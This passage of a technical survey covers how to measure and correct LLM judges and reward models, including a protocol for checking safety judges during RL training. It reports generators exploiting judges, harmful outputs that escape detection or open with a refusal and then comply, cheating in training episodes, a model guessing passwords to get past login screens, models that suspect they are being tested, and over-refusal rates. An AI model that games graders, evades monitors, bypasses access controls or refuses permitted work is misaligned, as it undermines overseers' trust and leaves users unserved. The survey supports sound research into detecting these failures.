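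The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, so judge A would show a difference of about 6 points and judge B about 5. The choice is less clear for a filter, because judge A wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses and judge B only 69. A developer who withholds every flagged response might accept more missed violations to get fewer false alarms.

### The limit set by human disagreement

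All these measures treat the human grades as correct, but people often disagree. When Zapf and colleagues had four senior pathologists examine the same 50 breast cancer samples, agreement ranged from 96% on one feature to 10% on another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement of 66% and 63% between annotators on two widely used datasets of chatbot answers.

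An evaluator can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 78% of people prefer one and 22% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random then agree on 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, of the pairs, while an evaluator that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person on 78%. If people instead all agreed on 32% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people would still agree 66% of the time, but no evaluator could agree with a randomly chosen person more often than that.

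If people agree 66% of the time on a two-way choice, the highest agreement an evaluator can reach with one person's labels is between 66% and 78%. A score of 90% on such a dataset would be a reason to check whether the test labels had leaked into the evaluator's training. Collecting several grades per item shows where people disagree, and comparing the evaluator with the majority grade raises this limit.

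### Calibration

Some judges output a probability that an answer is good. Such a judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability really are good.

A judge can be well calibrated but unable to tell good answers from bad, or the reverse. If 70% of a set of answers are good, a judge that gives every answer a 70% probability of being good is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the good from the bad. A judge that gives good answers 99% and bad ones 90% separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. With this second judge, a developer who accepts everything above 50% would accept all the answers, and one who averages the probabilities would estimate that 96% are good rather than 70%.

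Moving the threshold to 95% solves the problem of accepting bad answers. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's J, using labelled outputs that aren't also used to test the judge. The new threshold doesn't correct the average of 96%, because it doesn't change the probabilities. Rewards that depend only on which answer scores higher, like the one for J1's pointwise judge, don't encourage calibration.

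### Correcting a measured pass rate

A judge's pass rate usually differs from the true share of good outputs, because the judge rejects some good outputs and accepts some bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

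true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a generator's answers, and human labels show its sensitivity is 0.80 and its false-positive rate is 0.161. Its specificity is then 0.839, and the corrected pass rate is 0.439 / 0.639, or 69%. The original pass rate was too low because the judge rejected many good answers.

If the generator then trains against this judge, the false-positive rate might rise to 0.47. (Both false-positive rates come from Wang's experiments on judge exploitation, and the other figures are invented.) If the judge still passes 60% of answers and its sensitivity hasn't changed, the true rate is now 0.13 / 0.33, or 39%. A developer who reused the old correction would still report 69%, which is 30 points too high, while the uncorrected 60% is only 21 points too high.

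*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction for a judge's errors still works when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Training a generator against the judge can change these rates, and so can switching to a different generator.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones differed greatly between generators, even though neither had trained against it. Mistral Large graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

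| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected grades put the wrong model ahead, and a shared correction made the error much larger. Separate corrections removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, a different method, calculates

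average human grade + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the human-graded outputs).

PPI++ needs human grades for each model's own outputs. The weight on the judge's grades, λ, shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human grades. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated that model's lead, and its confidence interval just missed the true value.

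On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction again gave Qwen a clear but false lead, of 8.9 points. The difference between the judge's J values for the two models on these questions could have been due to chance. A developer who checks for such a difference can therefore still be misled, especially when two models are close. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low.

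### Confidence intervals and the number of human labels

A corrected rate is uncertain because the judge graded only a sample of outputs, and because people labelled only some of them to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine both sources of uncertainty. Before small adjustments for limited samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²,

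where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s₀ the specificity and s₁ the sensitivity. The judge graded n outputs, and people labelled m₀ bad ones and m₁ good ones. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

In the example with the corrected rate of 69%, suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers and people labelled 100 bad and 100 good ones. The interval then runs from about 58% to 79%. If the judge graded a million answers, the margin of error would fall only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

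To get a margin of 5 points, the developer would need about 570 human labels on randomly chosen answers, even with unlimited grades from the judge. Estimating the pass rate directly from human labels, without a judge, would take only about 330 for the same margin. This judge makes too many mistakes for this correction to save any human work.

A sufficiently accurate judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can have a smaller variance than human grading with the same number of labels. If both are 90%, the judge helps when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. Whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task as well as the model. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough.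 GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Labelling takes much more work when violations are rare. If an evaluator catches about 80% of violations, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 violations. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, people would have to read about 250,000 random messages to find that many. A developer can use another classifier to find likely violations, but the sample will leave out the kinds of violation that classifier misses.

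### Benchmarks for judges

Developers can avoid most of this labelling by using public benchmarks, though these test a judge on other people's outputs and labels. *RewardBench 2* (2025) presents four answers to each question, one of which is the best. In the version for language-model judges, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if it gives the best answer a higher score than each of the other three.

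Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested recent general models on 1,753 of the benchmark's questions, leaving out one subset that uses different scoring rules. GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% when it graded each answer once. Averaging eight scores per answer raised this to 81.5%, and adding a sentence about what to look for in each category brought it to 83.6%. A smaller, cheaper model reached 85.8% with the same methods, the highest result in the study.

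Much of the improvement from averaging may come from breaking ties, which count as failures and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Results also differ widely between categories, which the total score doesn't show. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 34% of questions about precise formatting instructions. Lail and Markham, who work for the evaluation company Composo AI, turned off the models' extended reasoning, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

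Earlier sections covered the other main benchmarks. The best scores reported there were 75.7% for o3 on JudgeBench's difficult pairs, 87.5% for JudgePanel on RM-Bench's tests of subtle errors and style, and 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 on PPE's mix of human preferences and answers of known correctness. The JudgeBench and PPE scores are from 2025 models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

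### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Developers often use these benchmarks to choose a source of reward, but a higher score doesn't reliably lead to a better generator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, compared benchmark scores with the results of RLHF training. Among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results.

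*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the generator trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different generators. The study also found that accuracy alone may not fully reflect over-optimisation.

*RewardBench 2* reports on generators trained with PPO against reward models of varying quality. Six of the reward models scored between 59.9% and 68.7% on the benchmark, but the resulting generators differed by less than a point on later tests. Other reward models scored well on the benchmark and were good at choosing the best of several finished answers, but gave worse results in PPO training. These reward models had started from a different model than the generator or were trained on different kinds of prompts. A benchmark score may therefore be a better predictor of how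 well a reward model selects answers than of how well it trains a generator.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured judges' accuracy and usefulness in the same experiments. They used GRPO to train generators with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b, checked each answer against a rubric. In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion as true or false or scored it from 0 to 10.

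With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate in all four settings, but they produced the better generator in seven of eight comparisons, probably because finer scores produce fewer ties. Suppose six of eight answers earn a reward of 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO can't learn which of the tied answers is better. A less accurate score that separates them can be more useful, provided it is right more often than wrong.

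The other comparisons better fit the usual expectation that a more accurate judge trains a better generator. Grading all the criteria in a single call made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings, and produced the better generator in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the best generator in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. Accuracy is therefore some evidence of a judge's usefulness, but not enough on its own to choose a reward.

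Many of the differences between generators were small. On HealthBench, for example, the 0-to-10 scores from gpt-oss-20b raised the smaller generator's result from 0.158 to 0.164, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The gold labels came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the finished generators. The study therefore compares accuracy and usefulness as other models measure them, and people might rank the generators differently.

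### Checks that need no human labels

A developer can test whether an evaluator is consistent, without knowing which answers are right, by running it several times on the same output and checking how much the scores vary. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) points out that scores vary much more for some answers than for others, so grading every answer the same number of times wastes some gradings.

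One method divides gradings among answers in proportion to the variance of each answer's scores. If two answers have variances of 4 and 1 and there are ten gradings to divide, the first gets eight and the second two. Both average scores then have a variance of 0.5. With five gradings each, the variances would be 0.8 and 0.2. In tests, the method needed about half as many gradings as the nearest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error. But it assumes that a judge's average score for an answer is the true score, so extra gradings reduce random variation but don't correct any bias.

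Another check is whether a judge's verdict changes when two answers swap order. Feng and colleagues had 13 general models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, with every pair shown in both orders, and measured how often the two verdicts contradicted each other. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted on 7.2% of pairs. When all six came from the same model, the figure was 25.0%, and every other judge did worse. The second test is closer to GRPO, where all the answers in a group come from one generator.

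Training a judge doesn't always make it more consistent. On the harder test, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM, trained with GRPO, gave contradictory judgements on 64.3% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for its starting model. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%.

People were also inconsistent, at rates of 14.5% on the easier test and 33.2% on the harder one. These rates aren't directly comparable with the models' because different people judged the two orders, so they include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

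A judge's preferences should also be transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder test, the average was 4.1. Contradictions between the two orders account for at least 3.75 of these changes, since each affected pair needs at least one, so the transitivity check added little information for this judge.

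If the answers have a true ranking, each required change corresponds to at least one wrong verdict, so at least 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were wrong, and the real share could be much higher. Across the 13 models, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on labelled questions from RewardBench 2, so measuring inconsistency is a useful way to screen general models.

That correlation may not hold for a judge that learned a simple shortcut in training. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict on every run, whichever answer comes first. Its preferences are also transitive, so it would pass all these checks even if the longer answer were always wrong.

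## Testing an evaluator while a model is trained against it

A test of an evaluator's agreement on existing outputs can miss a flaw that affects only rare answers. Those answers may become common once a generator is trained against the evaluator.

In a robotics example from *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner compared 256 possible plans using a scorer learned from preference labels. On a drawer task, one scorer was 88% accurate on held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Another scorer had a correlation of 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals. The fixed test therefore overrated the first scorer and underrated the second.

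*EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers must check a reward on the responses that a generator produces during training. *CriticHack* (2026), another robotics study, recommends also monitoring outcomes with measurements that don't depend on the reward. Without such measurements, errors can go unnoticed. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studied systems where a verifier decides which of a cheap model's answers to accept, and found that the error measures calculated through the verifier stayed at about 3% while the true error rate reached 32%. The exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues can warn of known exploits before training, but not of ones that nobody has thought to test.

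### A protocol in four stages

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test a safety judge before and during training. Its main example is Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability and no explanation. The question is whether a response contains content that meaningfully helps cause harm.

If p is the probability of harm, Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A response with a p of 0.02 has a confidence of 0.98 and passes without further checks. A response with a p of 0.40 has a confidence of only 0.60, so a developer can send it to a stronger judge. The greatest danger comes from harmful responses that Jev confidently passes, because the stronger judge never sees them. The protocol looks for these confident misses in four stages:

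1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the question and the confidence threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. For Jev, it was 0.93.
2. The developer runs the judge on a larger set of human-labelled responses to find out which kinds of mistake it makes confidently.
3. The developer trains a generator with the judge's reward and tracks how much harm the judge confidently passes.
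4. People label a sample of responses from the end of training.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Good calibration doesn't prevent such misses. If a calibrated judge gives each of 1,000 responses a 3% chance of being harmful, about 30 of them will be. When Lee and colleagues added claims of safety or authority to harmful responses, no confident verdict was reversed. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then have needed the stronger judge.

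### The share and the amount of passed harm

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm that Jev assigned. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was 1 minus the probability Jev assigned to the response being a refusal.

Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, served as references. They labelled responses as harmful or safe but never supplied any reward. Lee and colleagues used these labels to calculate two measures for the responses to harmful prompts:

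share = harmful responses confidently passed / all harmful responses

amount = harmful responses confidently passed / all responses.

The table works through an invented example with 1,000 responses at each point.

| Point in training | Harmful | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| Late, first possibility | 40 | 10 | 25% | 1% |
| Late, second possibility | 60 | 40 | 67% | 4% |

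In the first late case, training removes the harm that Jev catches faster than the harm it misses, so the missed share of harm rises although the missed amount falls. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. In the second case, which they call escape, the generator produces more of the harm that Jev misses, so both the share and the amount rise. The total number of harmful responses also falls in the second case, from 200 to 60, so an ordinary safety score would improve even though Jev was missing more harm.

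The protocol compares the amount in the first 50 steps with that in steps 150 to 299. A judge passes if the 95% interval for the change is entirely below zero. If it is entirely above zero, the developer needs a different judge or a different form of reward. If the interval includes zero, or if the second reference shows a significant rise, the decision goes to the human audit.

Lee and colleagues ran 11 training runs with Jev's probability as the reward, including four that also rewarded helpfulness. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs when measured with Qwen3Guard, the main reference, and the fall was significant in seven. The share rose in nine. The amount fell in 10 runs when measured with gpt-oss-120b. The table gives Qwen3Guard's results for some of the Llama runs, early and late in training.

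| Reward | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev, probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev, binary | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev, binary, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

### Probability and binary rewards

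The binary reward was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Although the judge was the same, passed harm rose significantly in both runs, which meets the protocol's definition of escape. Attack success on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would probably have accepted the reward.

One likely cause is that a binary reward more often gives every answer in a group the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the group. For example, a refusal with a harm probability of 0.01 and a subtly harmful answer with a harm probability of 0.05 both earn 1 under the binary reward, but 0.99 and 0.95 under the probability reward. For harmful prompts, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of groups with the binary reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability reward.

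Lee and colleagues also suggest that the other groups gave too large a signal under the binary reward, because their rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06. But Lee and colleagues divided each group's rewards by that group's standard deviation, which should remove most of the difference.

The evidence for escape comes from two runs with one generator, because Jev's binary reward was not tested on Qwen. In a later breakdown by topic, the rise was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. gpt-oss-120b's labels showed no significant change on those prompts, so this result depends on Qwen3Guard's labels.

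### Helpfulness and over-refusal

A generator can also reduce harm by becoming less useful. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a version of the reward that added Jev's helpfulness rating on harmless prompts. The table gives the results of two runs for each reward, in percent. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that look risky. For the win rate, gpt-oss-120b compared each trained model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's.

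| Generator and reward | Attack success | Over-refusal | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | – |
| Llama, probability | 4.0 and 15.3 | 25.6 and 15.7 | 22.7 and 34.1 |
| Llama, binary | 16.3 and 16.7 | 9.0 and 24.0 | 27.5 and 33.9 |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7 and 3.3 | 42.8 and 22.9 | 59.4 and 53.2 |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0 | 17.9 | – |
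| Qwen, probability | 5.3 and 4.7 | 47.8 and 76.9 | 16.8 and 19.7 |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7 and 11.7 | 70.2 and 26.6 | 44.1 and 46.5 |

The probability reward alone made both generators much less helpful, and Llama's answers shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283. Adding the helpfulness rating restored most of Qwen's lost helpfulness and made Llama more helpful than it was at the start. Over-refusal remained a problem, particularly for Qwen, and its rate varied too much between runs of the same method for two runs to establish what is typical. Nobody checked the win rates against human preferences.

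Results could also change sharply within a run. In one Llama run, where gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts supplied the reward on harmful prompts, attack success was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing several checkpoints, not only the last.

### The human audit

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. These included 60 that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard, the reference, had labelled unsafe or controversial. The annotators judged only eight of the 60 (13.3%) harmful, so Qwen3Guard's labels had greatly overstated how often Jev passed harmful responses. The two measures count only the responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe, and the annotators judged two of those 18 (11.1%) harmful.

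The amounts in the earlier table are therefore better evidence of a trend than of the true level of harm. They show a trend in real harm only if the reference's false-alarm rate stays roughly constant during training. The audit couldn't test this because it included no responses from early in training. It also included none from the binary-reward runs, so people haven't confirmed that the additional passed harm in those runs was real.

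The audit found a total of 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. gpt-4o-mini, the stronger judge in the study's delegation experiments, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others. With so few cases, a judge that caught one of the 10 could have a true detection rate as high as about 45%, but the result gives little reason to expect a second judge to solve the problem.

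Some of the 10 may not be clear mistakes. The annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.21, and never both labelled a confident miss harmful. When they disagreed, one annotator's label was final. Jev's misses may therefore be mostly cases that people also find hard to judge, and a more precise definition of harm might help more than a better judge.

The stronger judges were more useful when Jev was uncertain. People labelled nine of 40 such responses as harmful. Of those nine, gpt-4o-mini caught seven and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight. However, gpt-4o-mini also flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8%. Using gpt-4o-mini's verdicts in training raised Llama's over-refusal to 49.7% and 39.3%, without a clear gain in safety.

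### Repeating the stages when the judge changes

A company can update a commercial judge while a developer is still using it. After an update, the protocol requires the developer to repeat all the offline checks, confirm that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and repeat the training test. The developer keeps the old threshold unless it fails the rule. A developer who switches to a different judge must repeat all four stages.

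Keeping the threshold fixed prevents it from shifting with random variation. When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, recalculating the threshold would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 labelled responses. This might have let more harmful responses pass without a second check, even if the judge was no better than before.

Repeating the offline checks on 4,324 items cost $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old version, and neither had any confident false alarms. The two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. High agreement alone would not have been enough, because misses are rare and a change in 1% of verdicts could affect many of them.

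The training test is a weaker check of the rule because the judge and the generator changed together. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the old version of Jev and Qwen with the new one. A direct comparison would train the same generator once with each version.

### Choosing the reference

The result of the training test also depends on which model is used to judge harm. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with the guard model WildGuard in two Llama runs. The amount of passed harm barely changed when judged by Qwen3Guard, but when judged by gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Only the first rise was significant. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had requested. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer relying on it alone would have missed the pattern.

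Adding references helps less if they share errors, as with ensembles used for reward. In the offline checks, WildGuard and another guard model, Llama-Guard-3, each missed about half of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about three if its errors had been unrelated to Jev's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) likewise found that language-model judges were mostly wrong on the same items as Jev.

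Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more strongly related among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes the judges share.

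Rule-based references need checking too. Wang inspected 300 answers from runs in which the generator's answer format had changed. A judge had accepted all of them, and a rule had marked them wrong. The rule had misread 5.7% of them. A change in format can therefore look like exploitation of the judge if nobody reads the outputs.

### The size of an audit

Human labels avoid the errors that models share, but finding rare failures requires large samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer needs to check a number of random responses roughly equal to 3 divided by the failure rate, which is about 300 for a rate of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

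Measuring a change takes more work than finding one example. If the true rate of passed harm fell from 1.5% to 0.5%, people would have to label about 1,550 responses from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. The number would be higher if several responses came from the same prompt, because their faults tend to be similar.

Lee and colleagues made their small audit more informative by drawing half of it from responses on which Jev was uncertain or disagreed with Qwen3Guard. They drew nearly all the rest from responses that both judges considered safe, and based on human labels, an estimated 0.1% of that group was harmful. Most responses from late in training belong to that group, so the number of harmful responses that both judges missed could be about as large as the number that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard correctly labelled unsafe. Each estimate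 depends on only two harmful responses, so either could be far off.

Some failures are too rare for any practical audit to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

### Other warning signs during training

The form of the outputs can reveal a problem before anyone has checked their content. In *ScalePRM* (2025), generators rewarded for individual solution steps wrote more and more steps as their reward rose. Under another reward, a generator learned to end its answer with unrelated problems that it could solve, and its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell almost to zero. Under a third, solutions collapsed to a single step. A developer can easily plot the number of steps, the length and the format of answers, and read a sample when any of them changes suddenly.

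Accuracy on the training problems gives a late warning at best. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge began accepting many more wrong answers before the generator's training accuracy peaked. When developers have a written rubric, the self-internalization gap can provide another signal.

*SimHack* (2026) points out that a generator that rarely cheats at first may discover an exploit and then quickly use it more and more. Changing the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of responses per prompt can alter when this happens. A short trial with different settings may therefore miss a failure that appears in the full run.

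*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) repeats training with several random seeds and continues until any cheating has stabilised. It counts a run as hacked if exploits outnumber correct responses or if accuracy falls below half of the original model's. This is a clear way to compare training methods, but a developer of a safety-critical model would want to stop training much earlier.

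### Practice at AI companies

Anthropic monitors many of these signs when it trains its own models. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.8 checked episodes from every training step of Mythos 5.1 for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task. On one large group of coding tasks, about 0.06% of episodes involved cheating that earned reward, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20–28% of episodes for all the recent models on shared tasks. Because another Claude model identified the cheating, these figures may omit methods that neither model classifies as cheating.

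Anthropic also measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader when the prompt hadn't. It did so in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little during training. The rate was about 5% at the end of training on alignment and harmlessness. Most of these remarks did not lead to cheating, but they show that the model often considered how its work would be graded.

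OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ways to keep final tests separate from training. OpenAI wrote some of its alignment tests only after training had finished. In its fixed tests of resistance to harmful requests, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

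Separate tests are less informative if a model recognises them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Claude models released in November 2026 more often suspected they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training and on outside testers.

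Reading training episodes revealed a serious flaw in Mythos 5.1's training. Some computer-use tasks presented a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded it for guessing one or finding a way around the screen. In a later test with different tasks, the model tried to guess login details every time. Anthropic then reviewed all its computer-use tasks and found that about half encouraged cheating or left obvious opportunities for it. It removed those tasks from future training until it could fix them.

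Anthropic had tested new tasks for such flaws before using them, but the older models it tested with couldn't find some of the exploits. It also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its tests. A developer may therefore need to repeat checks when the generator becomes more capable, as well as when the judge changes. Anthropic found that weaker models could find more of the exploits in advance if given much more computing time and suitable instructions.
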